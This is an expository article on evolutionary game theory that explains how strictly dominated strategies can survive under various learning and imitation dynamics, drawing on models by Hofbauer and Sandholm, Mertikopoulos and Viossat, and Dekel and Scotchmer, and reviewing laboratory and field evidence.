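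The copy does better under the Smith rule because players compare its payoff with their own. A Rock player who is losing to Paper gains by switching to almost any other strategy, including the copy. Under BNN, the copy attracts players only when it earns more than the population average, which is harder when many players are already doing well with Scissors.

### The general theorem

We rarely know exactly which rules people follow, so Hofbauer and Sandholm also proved a theorem that applies to any rule that meets four conditions.

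- **Continuity:** a small change in payoffs or shares produces only a small change in how fast the shares move.
- **Positive correlation:** whenever the population is moving, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster. Formally, the sum of each strategy's payoff times its share's rate of change is positive.
- **Nash stationarity:** the population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- **Innovation:** away from equilibrium, if an unused strategy is a best reply, some people start using it.

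For every such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy's share stays above some positive level forever from most starting points. This is more surprising because positive correlation excludes rules that keep every strategy alive through random mutation. But positive correlation does not require better strategies to have higher per-capita growth rates than worse ones, as monotone dynamics do. The copy can therefore grow relative to Scissors while the population as a whole moves towards higher payoffs.

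The proof needs a game in which the population keeps changing under every rule that meets the four conditions. Under some of these rules, the population might settle down in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so Hofbauer and Sandholm designed the hypnodisk game. It has three strategies, and each population state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The centre is the state in which all three strategies have equal shares, and around it are two circles, one inside the other.

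Inside the smaller circle, each strategy's payoff equals its share. Common strategies do better, so positive correlation drives the population away from equal shares. Outside the larger circle, each strategy's payoff is two thirds minus its share. Rare strategies do better there, which drives the population back towards equal shares. Between the circles, the direction in which the payoffs push the population rotates gradually from outward to inward. No state in this ring is an equilibrium, so the population enters the ring and circles in it forever.

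The last step again adds an exact copy of one strategy. If the population could keep circling in the ring without anyone using the copy, it would pass through states where the original is the best reply. The copy would be equally good there, so by the innovation condition some people would adopt it, a contradiction. The copy therefore keeps a positive share and, as before, still does if its payoff is reduced by a small enough amount. The guaranteed share is one sixth if the rule treats all strategies alike, but it may be smaller because the theorem also allows rules that are biased against the copy.

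The hypnodisk game looks contrived, and its payoffs, unlike those in the tables so far, do not come from random meetings between pairs. Hofbauer and Sandholm reply that payoffs that respond nonlinearly to the shares are common in applications. In models of road traffic, for example, delays rise faster and faster as more drivers choose the same road. Hofbauer and Sandholm use the hypnodisk game because it works for all the rules at once. For the Smith rule and BNN, the simpler table at the start of this section is enough.

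### Imitation with a little searching

The theorem does not apply to the replicator equation because the equation is not innovative, meaning that it never introduces unused strategies. The replicator equation eliminates dominated strategies, but they can survive if players even occasionally consider strategies without copying someone else. Hofbauer and Sandholm combined nine tenths of the replicator rule with one tenth of the Smith rule in a rock-paper-scissors game where a win scores 1 and a loss −1.1, and found that a slightly inferior copy of Scissors survived.

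To see why so little searching matters, suppose that Scissors has 30 percent of the population and the copy has 1 percent. Under pure imitation, the chance of considering either one is proportional to its share. Under the combined rule, the weights are 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 0.37 for Scissors and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109 for the copy. Relative to its share, the copy's weight is almost nine times that of Scissors. A small *d* cannot offset this advantage while many people are switching to the two strategies.

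Under pure imitation, even a tiny *d* decides the long-run result. Occasional searching pulls the ratio of the copy to Scissors towards one, and *d* then has to overcome that pull. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore consider the replicator equation's elimination of dominated strategies fragile. If a population mostly imitates but sometimes searches, the theorem for pure imitation may predict the wrong long-run result, even though its assumption holds for nearly every individual decision.

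### Exact and approximate best replies

The rule of switching to the current best reply, which Gilboa and Matsui introduced in 1991, does eliminate the copy. As a formula, this best-response rule is

$$\dot x=B(x)-x$$

where *B*(*x*) is a best reply to the population state *x*. Nobody ever switches to the copy, so its share falls by a factor of a thousand in 6.9 units of time, for any positive *d*. The population still cycles among Rock, Paper and Scissors, so cycling alone is not enough for the copy to survive.

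This rule violates continuity. If *d* changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, everyone who would have chosen Scissors chooses the copy instead, and Scissors dies out. The logit rule makes people's choices less exact. Those who reconsider choose strategy *i* with probability

$$L_i(x)=\frac{\exp(F_i(x)/\eta)}{\sum_k\exp(F_k(x)/\eta)}$$

and the shares follow *ẋ* = *L*(*x*) − *x*. The noise level *η* measures how imprecise the choices are. People choose as if they misjudged each payoff by a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.28*η*, then took whichever strategy looked best.

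Since Scissors always earns *d* more than the copy, people who reconsider choose the copy exp(−*d*/*η*) times as often as Scissors, whatever everyone else is doing. In the long run, the ratio of the two shares is the same:

$$\frac{x_C}{x_S}\longrightarrow\exp(-d/\eta)$$

The effect of a payoff margin *d* of 0.1 depends on how accurately people judge payoffs. If *η* is also 0.1, the copy ends up with about 37 percent as many users as Scissors. If people judge payoffs more accurately, with *η* at 0.01, the copy has fewer than one user for every 20,000 Scissors players.

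Unlike under the Smith rule and BNN, the copy survives under the logit rule even when the population settles, because the logit rule always gives every strategy some probability. Cycling still affects how common the copy becomes. The general theorem does not cover the logit rule, since the rule's resting points are not exactly Nash equilibria. Hofbauer and Sandholm found that when both *η* and *d* are very small, the copy's share can repeatedly approach 2/7. Scissors and the copy together reach 4/7 at the peak of the cycle, and if *d* is also small compared with *η*, they split this share almost equally. More noise shrinks the cycle and lowers this peak, but it lets the copy remain common at larger values of *d*.

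### Would people notice?

Hofbauer and Sandholm doubt that people in large games would notice that Scissors is always better than the copy and stop using the copy. In their model, a Paper player who considers the copy compares it only with Paper and correctly finds that it has a higher payoff. To avoid switching to the copy, the player would also have to compare it with Scissors, which he or she is not using.

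People who play the copy compare it with Scissors, but under the Smith rule they switch slowly because the difference is small. With *d* = 0.1, they switch to Scissors at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, so it would take them ten units on average if nothing else attracted them. Before then, Rock may become much more attractive, and they switch to Rock instead. Later, people who have not learned to avoid the copy switch to it from Paper.

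This reply is convincing when there are many strategies and the margin is small, but less so for the largest margins in the simulations. Someone choosing among four strategies would probably notice that one always pays 0.66 less than another. The Smith rule also assumes that people know the current payoff of any strategy they consider, even one that nobody is using. Someone with that much information might well look at more than one alternative before switching. Experiments could test how people make these comparisons.

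### Laboratory evidence

In experiments, people can be slow to give up dominated strategies, though not necessarily because of cycles. In *What Does it Take to Eliminate the use of a Strategy*, Van Huyck, Rankin and Battalio (1999) tested a strategy that was dominated only by a mixture but could earn more than the average if play cycled widely enough. Paying participants directly in money was the least effective way to make them stop using it. Paying them in chances to win money worked best, but they still used the strategy about 10 percent of the time by the end of a session. The researchers found no sign of the growing cycles that would have made it worth using, so imprecise choices, as in the logit rule, are a more likely explanation.

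Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, had 144 people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy called Dumb. Dumb is never the best reply to any single strategy, but it does well against an even mix of the other three, so it is not dominated. Half the population plays Dumb at the Nash equilibrium. Theory predicted that play would settle near this equilibrium in one version of the game, but that in the other it would cycle among Rock, Paper and Scissors and Dumb would disappear.

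With high payments, participants chose Dumb 26 percent of the time in the version where cycles were predicted and 38 percent of the time in the stable version. The difference was in the predicted direction, but Dumb was far from disappearing. When Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, participants seemed to respond almost entirely to the payoffs they had received, and hardly at all to what other strategies would have earned. This is evidence against the Smith, BNN, best-response and logit rules as literal descriptions of these players, because all four depend on the payoffs of strategies a player did not choose.

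The original analysis reported no cycles, but *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments* (Wang, 2013) found them in the same data by measuring how the population state rotated from one period to the next. Play tended to move from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock in all four treatments. The rotation was strongest in the high-payment treatment with predicted cycles, where participants used Dumb least.

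Cycles were much easier to see when people could adjust continuously. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had groups of eight play for three minutes at a time, and each person earned payoffs against the group's average choice. A coloured map on the screen showed what every choice would currently earn. The loss from losing was five times the gain from winning in the unstable games, and the gain was five times the loss in the stable game. When choices adjusted gradually, a typical period contained around ten cycles, and the cycles changed direction when the researchers reversed which strategy beat which.

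The cycles were larger in the unstable games, as predicted, but they also persisted in the stable game, where theory predicted that they would die out. They were smaller than exact best replies would produce, and noisy best replies fitted them better. An inferior copy of Scissors might survive under these conditions, although participants would be able to see at every moment how much lower its payoff was. None of the games in this experiment had such a copy, and adding one would test Hofbauer and Sandholm's mechanism directly.

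Hiding the payoffs would make the test more favourable to the copy. *Pulse in collapse* (Wang and Wang, 2023) describes an experiment in which 72 students played a small poker game in fixed pairs for 1,000 rounds without seeing the payoff table. Each player had eight strategies, most of which iterated elimination deletes. Play moved closer to equilibrium over time, but there were also "pulses", in which a dominated strategy became more common for a while before fading. These pulses resemble B's temporary success in the previous section, which ended once the strategy B exploited had gone, but in rock-paper-scissors with an inferior copy, the players whom the copy exploits keep coming back.

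## Imitation that favours rare or common strategies

The copy of Scissors survived because people who search through all the strategies consider a rare one as readily as a common one. People who only imitate can't do this because they learn of a strategy by meeting someone who uses it. Even so, Mertikopoulos and Viossat showed that some kinds of imitation favour rare strategies and others favour common ones, and that either bias can keep a dominated strategy in the population. In their simplest example, a strategy that always earns a third less than the alternative persists in a fifth of the population.

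### The two steps of imitation

Imitation has the same two steps as search: finding a strategy to consider, then deciding whether to adopt it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat write the rate at which a user of strategy *i* switches to strategy *j* as

$$\rho_{ij}=x_j\,\lambda_{ij}(x)\;r_{ij}$$

Here *x*ⱼ*λ*ᵢⱼ is the chance of considering *j*, and the adoption rate *r*ᵢⱼ depends on payoffs. Someone who meets one random person considers *j* with probability *x*ⱼ, so *λ* is always 1. This is also true in the replicator equation and other monotone dynamics, which is why even a tiny payoff advantage is decisive there. If *λ* depends on how common the strategies are, a difference in shares can outweigh a difference in payoffs.

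Mertikopoulos and Viossat see the assumption as a leftover from biology. The replicator equation began as a model of reproduction, and researchers only later reinterpreted it as a model of imitation. People who imitate may well talk to several others before considering a change.

People might, for example, list the strategies used by the others they meet and pick one at random to consider. Someone who meets one user of A, two of B and two of C then considers each strategy with probability one third, although only one of the five people used A. This favours rare strategies as long as people sometimes meet at least three others. If they only ever meet two, this is the same as picking one of the two people at random.

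People might also look again after meeting someone who uses their own strategy, since they already know about it. Users of a common strategy meet each other more often, so they make more attempts to find an alternative. Looking again therefore helps rare strategies, as listing does, but by making users of common strategies more likely to leave rather than by attracting users to rare ones.

Other habits favour common strategies. People may consider switching to the strategy that most of the people they meet use. Or they may want reassurance, and consider switching only if nobody they meet uses their own strategy.

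Suppose 900 people use one strategy, 100 use another, and each person reconsiders once. The table shows how many would consider switching, on average.

| How people find a strategy to consider | Users of the common strategy who consider the rare one | Users of the rare strategy who consider the common one |
|---|---|---|
| Meet one person | 90 | 90 |
| List the strategies of three people | 122 | 86 |
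| Look again once after meeting their own type | 171 | 99 |
| Follow the majority of three people | 25 | 97 |
| Consider a change only if two people both differ from them | 9 | 81 |

If both strategies earn the same, so that people are equally likely to adopt either, the rare strategy gains users when people make lists or look again. It loses users when they follow the majority or seek reassurance.

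### Two strategies with fixed payoffs

Suppose that strategy 1 always earns *u*₁ and strategy 2 always earns a lower amount, *u*₂. People who reconsider try up to *m* times to meet a user of the other strategy. If they succeed, they copy that person with a probability proportional to that person's earnings.

A user of strategy 1 meets a user of strategy 2 on the first try with probability *x*₂, for the first time on the second try with probability *x*₁*x*₂, and so on. The total is *x*₂*λ*(*x*₁), where *λ*(*x*) = 1 + *x* + … + *x*ᵐ⁻¹. Subtracting the people who leave strategy 2 from those who join it gives

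$$\dot x_2=x_1x_2\,\bigl[u_2\,\lambda(x_1)-u_1\,\lambda(x_2)\bigr]$$

With one try, *λ* is 1 and this is the replicator equation, so strategy 2 dies out. With more tries, a very rare strategy 2 has an advantage. Nearly everyone then uses strategy 1, so *λ*(*x*₁) is close to *m*, while *λ*(*x*₂) is close to 1. Strategy 2 therefore grows from a small share if *mu*₂ is greater than *u*₁, or

$$u_2>\frac{u_1}{m}$$

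As strategy 2 spreads, *λ*(*x*₁) falls and *λ*(*x*₂) rises, so its growth stops at only one share. The population approaches that share from any starting point where both strategies are present.

For *m* = 2, *λ*(*x*) is 1 + *x*, and growth stops when *u*₂(1 + *x*₁) = *u*₁(1 + *x*₂). Writing *q* for the payoff ratio *u*₂/*u*₁ and replacing *x*₁ with 1 − *x*₂ gives

$$q(2-x_2)=1+x_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_2=\frac{2q-1}{1+q}$$

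A payoff ratio of 2/3 gives (1/3)/(5/3) = 0.2, and a ratio of 0.8 gives 0.6/1.8 = 1/3. More tries raise the share further.

| Payoff ratio *u*₂/*u*₁ | Long-run share with two tries | With three tries | With unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 33% |
| 2/3 | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 40% | 44% |

With unlimited tries, everyone who reconsiders eventually meets a user of the other strategy, and the shares end up in proportion to the payoffs.

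Strategy 2's final share can change even when the margin of dominance stays the same. With two tries and payoffs of 3 and 2, 20 percent of the population still plays strategy 2. Adding 10 to both payoffs leaves the margin at 1 but raises the payoff ratio from 2/3 to 12/13, and strategy 2's share rises to 44 percent. The extra 10 makes people almost equally willing to copy either strategy, so how often they come across each one matters more.

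This population settles, whereas the copy of Scissors survived only because the population cycled endlessly. At the resting point for payoffs of 3 and 2, each user of strategy 2 switches four times as often as each user of strategy 1. But strategy 1 has four times as many users, so equal numbers move in each direction. Some people switch to strategy 2 even though this lowers their payoff from 3 to 2, because they respond to what the other person earns without comparing it with their own payoff. The resting point is not a Nash equilibrium, since users of strategy 2 would earn more by switching to strategy 1.

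Mertikopoulos and Viossat also proved a more general version. If the first step favours rare strategies, a dominated strategy ends up with close to half of the population when its payoff disadvantage is small enough. The proof assumes that the rule varies continuously with payoffs and shares, that people always have some chance of adopting the strategy they consider, and that they treat strategies with equal payoffs alike when deciding.

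### When the common strategy has the advantage

A bias towards common strategies can let the dominated strategy take over completely. Suppose that people meet two others and consider a change only if both use the other strategy, again copying in proportion to its payoff. Then

$$\dot x_2=x_1x_2\,(x_2u_2-x_1u_1)$$

Strategy 2 grows whenever *x*₂*u*₂ is larger than *x*₁*u*₁, which happens when its share of the population is above *u*₁/(*u*₁ + *u*₂). If strategy 1 earns 5 and strategy 2 earns 4, strategy 2 takes over if it starts above 5/9 and dies out if it starts below. Even a strategy that earns half as much as the other takes over if it starts above two thirds.

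The equation is the same as the replicator equation for a coordination game, in which people earn *u*₁ or *u*₂ only when they meet someone who uses the same strategy. Mertikopoulos and Viossat point out that such populations can get stuck. If 90 percent use one strategy, the other has to earn more than nine times as much to spread. If a temporary bonus brings the other strategy up to 90 percent, it will stay more common after the bonus ends, even if it then earns slightly less.

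The best-known dominated strategy is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and researchers have long studied whether conformism, or copying the majority, can sustain it. In *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) combined conformist learning with learning based on payoffs. In their first model, a fraction *γ* of learning is conformist and works like a payoff of *s* times a strategy's share of the population, while the rest follows the game's payoffs. If a lone defector among cooperators earns *g* more than they do, cooperation is stable when *γs* exceeds (1 − *γ*)*g*.

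But conformism makes it harder for cooperation to become common, because rare cooperators earn lower payoffs and conformists tend not to copy rare strategies. After also modelling small populations and competition between groups, Molleman and colleagues concluded that conformism hinders the evolution of cooperation overall.

Models in which people interact only with their neighbours give mixed results. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (2009) reports that conformity hinders cooperation on networks where a few individuals have very many contacts. *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2014) reports that on a square grid, having some conformists in the population helps cooperators form compact clusters that protect them from extinction. Too many conformists can undo the benefit, because the clusters expand only if some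 people still choose strategies by payoff. In both models, defection only weakly dominates cooperation.

### When people compare payoffs first

If people switch only to a strategy that earns more than their own, strategy 2 dies out, as it would under the Smith rule. A bias in the first step can change how fast people abandon strategy 2, but nobody switches to it from strategy 1.

However, Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that imitation alone can still preserve a dominated strategy in games where play keeps cycling. Their theorem covers continuous rules under which people tend to move towards higher payoffs and, away from Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use gains users from other strategies or loses users to them. The rule must also favour either the rarer or the more common of two strategies with equal payoffs.

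If imitation favours the rarer of two strategies, for any level below 50 percent there is a four-strategy game in which a strictly dominated strategy's share eventually stays above that level from most starting points. If imitation favours the more common strategy, the same is true for any level below 100 percent, provided the dominated strategy starts out more common than the strategy that dominates it.

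The proof again adds a slightly inferior copy of one strategy to Hofbauer and Sandholm's hypnodisk game. A bias towards rare strategies keeps the copy's share close to the original's, while a bias towards common ones lets the copy replace the original if the copy starts out sufficiently more common. Mertikopoulos and Viossat bring the copy's share near 50 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second by shifting the centre of the cycle to a state where nearly everyone uses either the original or the copy.

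Mertikopoulos and Viossat also simulated rock-paper-scissors with the inferior copy of Scissors, letting people make up to four attempts to find someone with a different strategy and compare payoffs before switching. The copy survived when it earned 0.04 or 0.08 less than Scissors, in a game where a win earns 1 more than a draw. These margins are small, and the theorem guarantees survival only for a small enough margin. When people make lists instead, the rule is the replicator equation if they meet one person and approaches the Smith rule as they meet more people. Preliminary simulations suggest that with short lists, dominated strategies survive at smaller margins and in smaller numbers than under the Smith rule.

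The cycles can also come from outside the population. In another example, the population faces an opponent who alternates between two actions, L and R.

| | against L | against R |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Strategy 2** | 0 | 1 |
| **Strategy 3** | −ε | 1 − ε |

Strategy 2 dominates strategy 3. While the opponent plays L, people leave both for strategy 1. If strategy 2 is more common, its users reconsider their choice more often and so leave at a higher rate, which narrows its lead over strategy 3. When the opponent switches to R, users of strategy 1 return to both. If ε is small enough, strategy 3 eventually has nearly as many users as strategy 2, or even more, although everyone compares payoffs before switching.

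These results extend to people who learn the payoff of every strategy on their list and choose among the strategies with probabilities that vary smoothly. They do not cover people who learn all those payoffs and always adopt the best strategy.

### How people copy in practice

*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) provides good evidence that rare baby names can spread faster than common ones. It uses birth records to estimate how a name's growth depends on its popularity. In the United States, names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4 percent a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 declined by 1.6 percent. A rare name could therefore have a disadvantage of 2 percent a year for other reasons and still gain on the most common names. Records from France, Norway and the Netherlands showed a similar pattern.

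Parents may avoid common names because they want unusual ones, as Newberry and Plotkin suggest. A name's payoff then depends on how common it is. In Mertikopoulos and Viossat's model, a rare strategy gains only because of how people find strategies to consider. Birth records can't distinguish between these two explanations.

A bias towards common strategies requires people to copy common behaviour more than in proportion to its share, not just more often than rare behaviour. For example, if 60 percent of people use a strategy, someone who follows the majority of three random people meets this condition by picking it with probability 65 percent. Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers, do not show such a bias. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, point out that participants copied the group less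 than in proportion to its size, though they could also see the right answer for themselves. *The illusion of conformity* warns that people who learn independently may end up making the same choice, which can look like conformity.

Efferson and colleagues avoided both problems by having some participants learn from their own payoffs while others saw only how many of the first group had chosen each option. Some of the second group copied the majority disproportionately, and the rest ignored the numbers. Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, found that this bias was stronger when people had more options, so the usual experiments with two options may understate it. But Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, found no disproportionate copying outside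 the laboratory, when zoo visitors chose whether to write or draw on a card.

People can also learn whether to conform. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports an experiment in which the majority's choice brought higher rewards for one group of participants and lower rewards for another. Faced with new options, 92 percent of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30 percent of the second. Conformism might therefore weaken if it keeps people on a dominated strategy. But when nearly everyone uses that strategy, people have few chances to discover that the minority is doing better.

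The simple two-strategy examples also work only if people copy without comparing payoffs. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. Participants who could see their neighbours' earnings tended to imritate those who earned more, especially when the difference was large. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. If people usually compare payoffs, a bias in whom they consult can prevent a dominated strategy from dying out only where payoffs keep changing. The two-strategy examples fit situations where people can see that someone is doing well but cannot tell whether they would do better by switching.

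## A steady strategy dominated only by a mixture

Under the replicator equation and other monotone dynamics, a strategy's share of the population always shrinks relative to that of any single strategy that dominates it. If only a mixture dominates the strategy, there may be no single strategy against which its share always shrinks, because nobody need play the mixture and each strategy in it may sometimes earn less than the dominated one. The replicator equation still eliminates the dominated strategy, as an earlier section showed, but the proof relies on continuous growth. If the population reproduces in separate generations, the dominated strategy can take over without any searching or biased copying.

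### Wet years and dry years

Suppose an annual plant has three inherited strategies. T does well in wet years, B does well in dry years, and M does equally well in both. The payoff is the number of offspring per plant.

| | wet year | dry year |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 3 |
| **M** | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Half T, half B** | 2 | 2 |

The half-and-half mixture beats M by 0.2 in every year, so M is strictly dominated. Neither T nor B alone dominates it, since each does worse than M in one kind of year.

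Wet and dry years now alternate, and the population starts with 100 T plants, 100 B plants and 200 M plants. For comparison, the last row shows 200 plants that inherit the mixture, so each of their seeds becomes T or B with equal probability.

| | Start | After a wet year | After a dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| **M** | 200 | 360 | 648 |
| **Plants that inherit the mixture** | 200 | 400 | 800 |

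Over two years, T and B together grow from 200 plants to 600, while M grows from 200 to 648. The ratio of M to T and B combined therefore rises by 8 percent every two years. Without the plants in the last row, M goes from half of the population to more than 90 percent in 58 years, and T and B eventually die out.

The mixture's payoff of 2 is the arithmetic mean of 3 and 1. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a strategy's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of its payoffs. For T and B this is √(3 × 1), or about 1.73. M's payoff doesn't fluctuate, so its geometric mean is 1.8, and it grows faster than either. The geometric mean of unequal numbers is always lower than their arithmetic mean, and the difference increases with the size of the fluctuations.

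The plants in the last row do achieve the arithmetic mean, because half of them are always suited to the year. Among the ordinary T and B plants, three quarters are T after a wet year, so most of them have the strategy that will do badly in the dry year that follows.

Whether dominated strategies die out can therefore depend on what offspring can inherit. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) proved that if individuals can inherit mixtures and every mixture is present at the start, dominated strategies die out even when generations are separate, as do strategies deleted in later rounds of elimination. The exact dominating mixture need not be common, since similar mixtures also outperform the dominated strategy. A large enough random sample of mixtures at the start will very probably suffice.

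### Offspring that do not depend on the game

Plants may also produce some offspring whatever strategy they use. Biologists call this background fitness. If we add a constant *C* to every payoff, the mixture still leads M by 0.2, but the fluctuations become smaller relative to total growth. Over two years, T and B each multiply by (*C* + 3)(*C* + 1), and M multiplies by (*C* + 1.8)². M loses ground if

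$$(C+1.8)^2<(C+3)(C+1)$$

which simplifies to 0.24 < 0.4*C*, or *C* > 0.6.

To find the largest margin at which M can survive, let M earn 2 − ε instead of 1.8, so that ε is the margin of dominance. Since (*C* + 3)(*C* + 1) equals (*C* + 2)² − 1, M survives as long as (*C* + 2 − ε)² is at least (*C* + 2)² − 1. Taking square roots gives

$$\varepsilon\le (C+2)-\sqrt{(C+2)^2-1}$$

| Background fitness *C* | Two-year growth of T and B | Two-year growth of M when it earns 1.8 | Largest margin at which M can survive |
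|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.24 | 0.268 |
| 0.6 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.84 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 24 | 23.04 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 143 | 139.24 | 0.042 |

For large *C*, the limit is close to 1/(2(*C* + 2)). The numerator is the squared distance between T's payoffs and their average of 2. If T and B earned 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 1, the limit would be about a quarter as high. M can thus survive with a sizeable disadvantage only if payoffs fluctuate a lot relative to total growth.

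Adding a constant to all payoffs hurts the dominated strategy here, because steadiness then matters less, whereas it helped the dominated strategy in the previous section's imitation model.

### A game that creates its own fluctuations

The weather in this example changes regardless of what the plants do, but Dekel and Scotchmer found a game in which the population itself produces the changes. They added a fourth strategy, D, to a version of rock-paper-scissors. D earns the same payoff against each of the other three strategies.

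| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| **Paper** | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **D** | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

An even mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors earns 3.35/3, or about 1.117, against each of those three strategies and 0.1 against D, so it dominates D by about 0.017. No single strategy dominates D, because Rock, Paper and Scissors each lose to one of the others.

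Suppose that 80 percent of the population plays Rock, 15 percent Paper, 4 percent Scissors and 1 percent D. The payoffs are 0.895 for Rock, 2.031 for Paper, 0.394 for Scissors and 1.089 for D. Paper earns nearly twice as much as D, but so few individuals play it that the population average is only 1.047. D earns more than this average, so its share grows by 4 percent in the next generation.

The even mixture would earn 1.107 here, still slightly more than D earns. But the geometric mean of the payoffs to Rock, Paper and Scissors is only 0.894, so D's share grows by about 22 percent in one generation relative to the geometric mean of their three shares. When Rock, Paper and Scissors are equally common, they all earn the same payoff, so the geometric mean of their payoffs equals the even mixture's payoff and D declines relative to them.

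D can survive only if the population keeps moving away from equal shares. In continuous time, under the replicator equation, the population would spiral in to the equilibrium at equal shares, because a win raises the payoff by 1.35 relative to a draw and a loss lowers it by only 1. With separate generations, the population moves in jumps. Each jump starts in the same direction as the continuous path but continues in a straight line where that path curves inwards. Near the equilibrium, each generation takes the population about 13 percent further from it.

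Dekel and Scotchmer proved that, if all four strategies are present at the start, D dies out only when Rock, Paper and Scissors start with exactly equal shares. From any other start, a population with very little D would spiral outwards until one or two of Rock, Paper and Scissors were rare. The best reply would then be scarce, so D would earn more than the average and its share would rise again.

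D's share of the population repeatedly approaches one half, because the population moves from near one even split between two strategies to near the next. In each split, half of the population plays D and the other half plays Rock, Paper or Scissors, and both strategies earn 0.55.

The winning payoff of 2.35 comes from a narrow range. Below 2.3, D would be a best reply to the even mixture and would no longer be dominated. Above 2.4, D would earn less than the average in some populations near the edge, although Dekel and Scotchmer imposed this second limit only to simplify the proof. The even mixture's margin over D can be larger, rising to at least 0.1 if D earns 1.01 instead of 1.1 against the other three strategies. D would still grow whenever nearly everyone played the same strategy, because the average payoff in such a population is about 1. But in a population with only Rock and D, D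 would level off at about 9 percent.

To see whether D would disappear if its competitors could think, Dekel and Scotchmer considered individuals who inherit a rule instead of a strategy. The rule is to play the best reply to the previous generation. If everyone played Rock or D in the last generation, these optimisers all play Paper now, Scissors in the next generation and Rock in the one after. When two of them meet, they play the same strategy and each earn 1, while D earns 1.1 against them.

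Suppose half of the population inherits D and the other half are optimisers. D earns half of 1.1, which is 0.55. The optimisers earn 1 half of the time and 0.1 the other half, which also averages 0.55. D does better than the optimisers when they make up more than half of the population and worse when they make up less, so the population returns to an even split. Shortening the generations does not change this. The optimisers avoid D in every generation, but they never play the even mixture that dominates it.

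### Smaller steps and overlapping generations

*On the limit points of discrete selection dynamics* (Cabrales and Sobel, 1992) showed that the replicator model with separate generations also eliminates strategies that a mixture dominates, if each generation changes the shares by a small enough amount. This reconciles the survival of D with its elimination in continuous time.

One way to shrink the steps is to raise the background fitness, *C*. Each generation adds ln(*C* + *u*) to a strategy's log growth, where *u* is its payoff in that generation. When *C* is much larger than the payoffs, this is close to ln *C* + *u*/*C*, so differences in growth are nearly proportional to differences in payoff. In the plant example, the margin reduces M's log growth by about ε/(*C* + 2) per year, while M's steadiness gives it an advantage of about 1/(2(*C* + 2)²). The advantage falls faster than the reduction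 as *C* rises, so for any positive margin there is a *C* beyond which M dies out.

With a margin of 0.01, *C* has to exceed about 48. Even then, elimination can be slow. If *C* is 100, the ratio of M's share to T's takes about 138,000 years to fall by a factor of a thousand.

Viossat points out that for any given game, some *C* is large enough to eliminate every dominated strategy, but for any given *C*, some game has a margin small enough for a dominated strategy to survive. Viossat also proved that dominated strategies die out in every game if *C* increases over time, provided that it grows without limit but not too quickly. For example, they die out if *C* equals the number of the generation. If *C* equals the square of that number, the steps shrink so fast that the population may stop changing before the dominated strategies are gone.

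Overlapping generations have the same effect as background fitness. Suppose that at each step only a fraction τ of the population reproduces and dies, and the rest carry on as before. The number of individuals using a strategy with payoff *u* then multiplies by

$$1-\tau+\tau u=\tau\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}+u\right)$$

The factor τ outside the brackets is the same for every strategy, so it does not affect the shares. The remaining expression is the same as for separate generations with a background fitness of (1 − τ)/τ. If all the plants die every year, τ is 1 and the background fitness is zero. If half die, the background fitness is 1, which is enough to eliminate M when M earns 1.8. At that payoff, M is eliminated if fewer than 62.5 percent of the plants die each year.

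In Dekel and Scotchmer's game, the equilibrium starts to attract nearby populations when *C* exceeds about 2.9, which means replacing less than about 26 percent of the population at a time. A population that starts close to equal shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors then spirals inwards, and D dies out. As τ approaches zero, the model approaches the continuous-time replicator equation. Viossat cites a general result that enough overlap eliminates the strictly dominated strategies of any given game.

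### How payoffs turn into growth

Even continuous time does not guarantee elimination if payoffs are amounts of food, as in an earlier example, and an increasing function *f* converts them into growth:

$$\dot x_i=x_i\bigl[f(F_i(x))-\bar f(x)\bigr]$$

Here *f̄*(*x*) is the population's average growth. If *f* is linear, this is the replicator equation, apart from a change in speed. The next table uses the payoffs from the plant example, with wet and dry periods of equal length. In the long run, M gains on T and B if its growth is higher than their average.

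| Growth *f*(*u*) from food *u* | Average growth of T and B | Growth of M when it earns 1.8 | Largest margin at which M can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *u* | 0.549 | 0.588 | 0.268 |
| √*u* | 1.366 | 1.342 | 0.134 |
| *u* | 2 | 1.8 | none |
| *u*² | 5 | 3.24 | none |

The logarithm gives the same limit as separate generations without background fitness, because it turns multiplication into addition. With the square root, M dies out when it earns 1.8 but takes over when it earns 1.9, although the mixture still earns 2. In the last two rows, M cannot survive at any positive margin.

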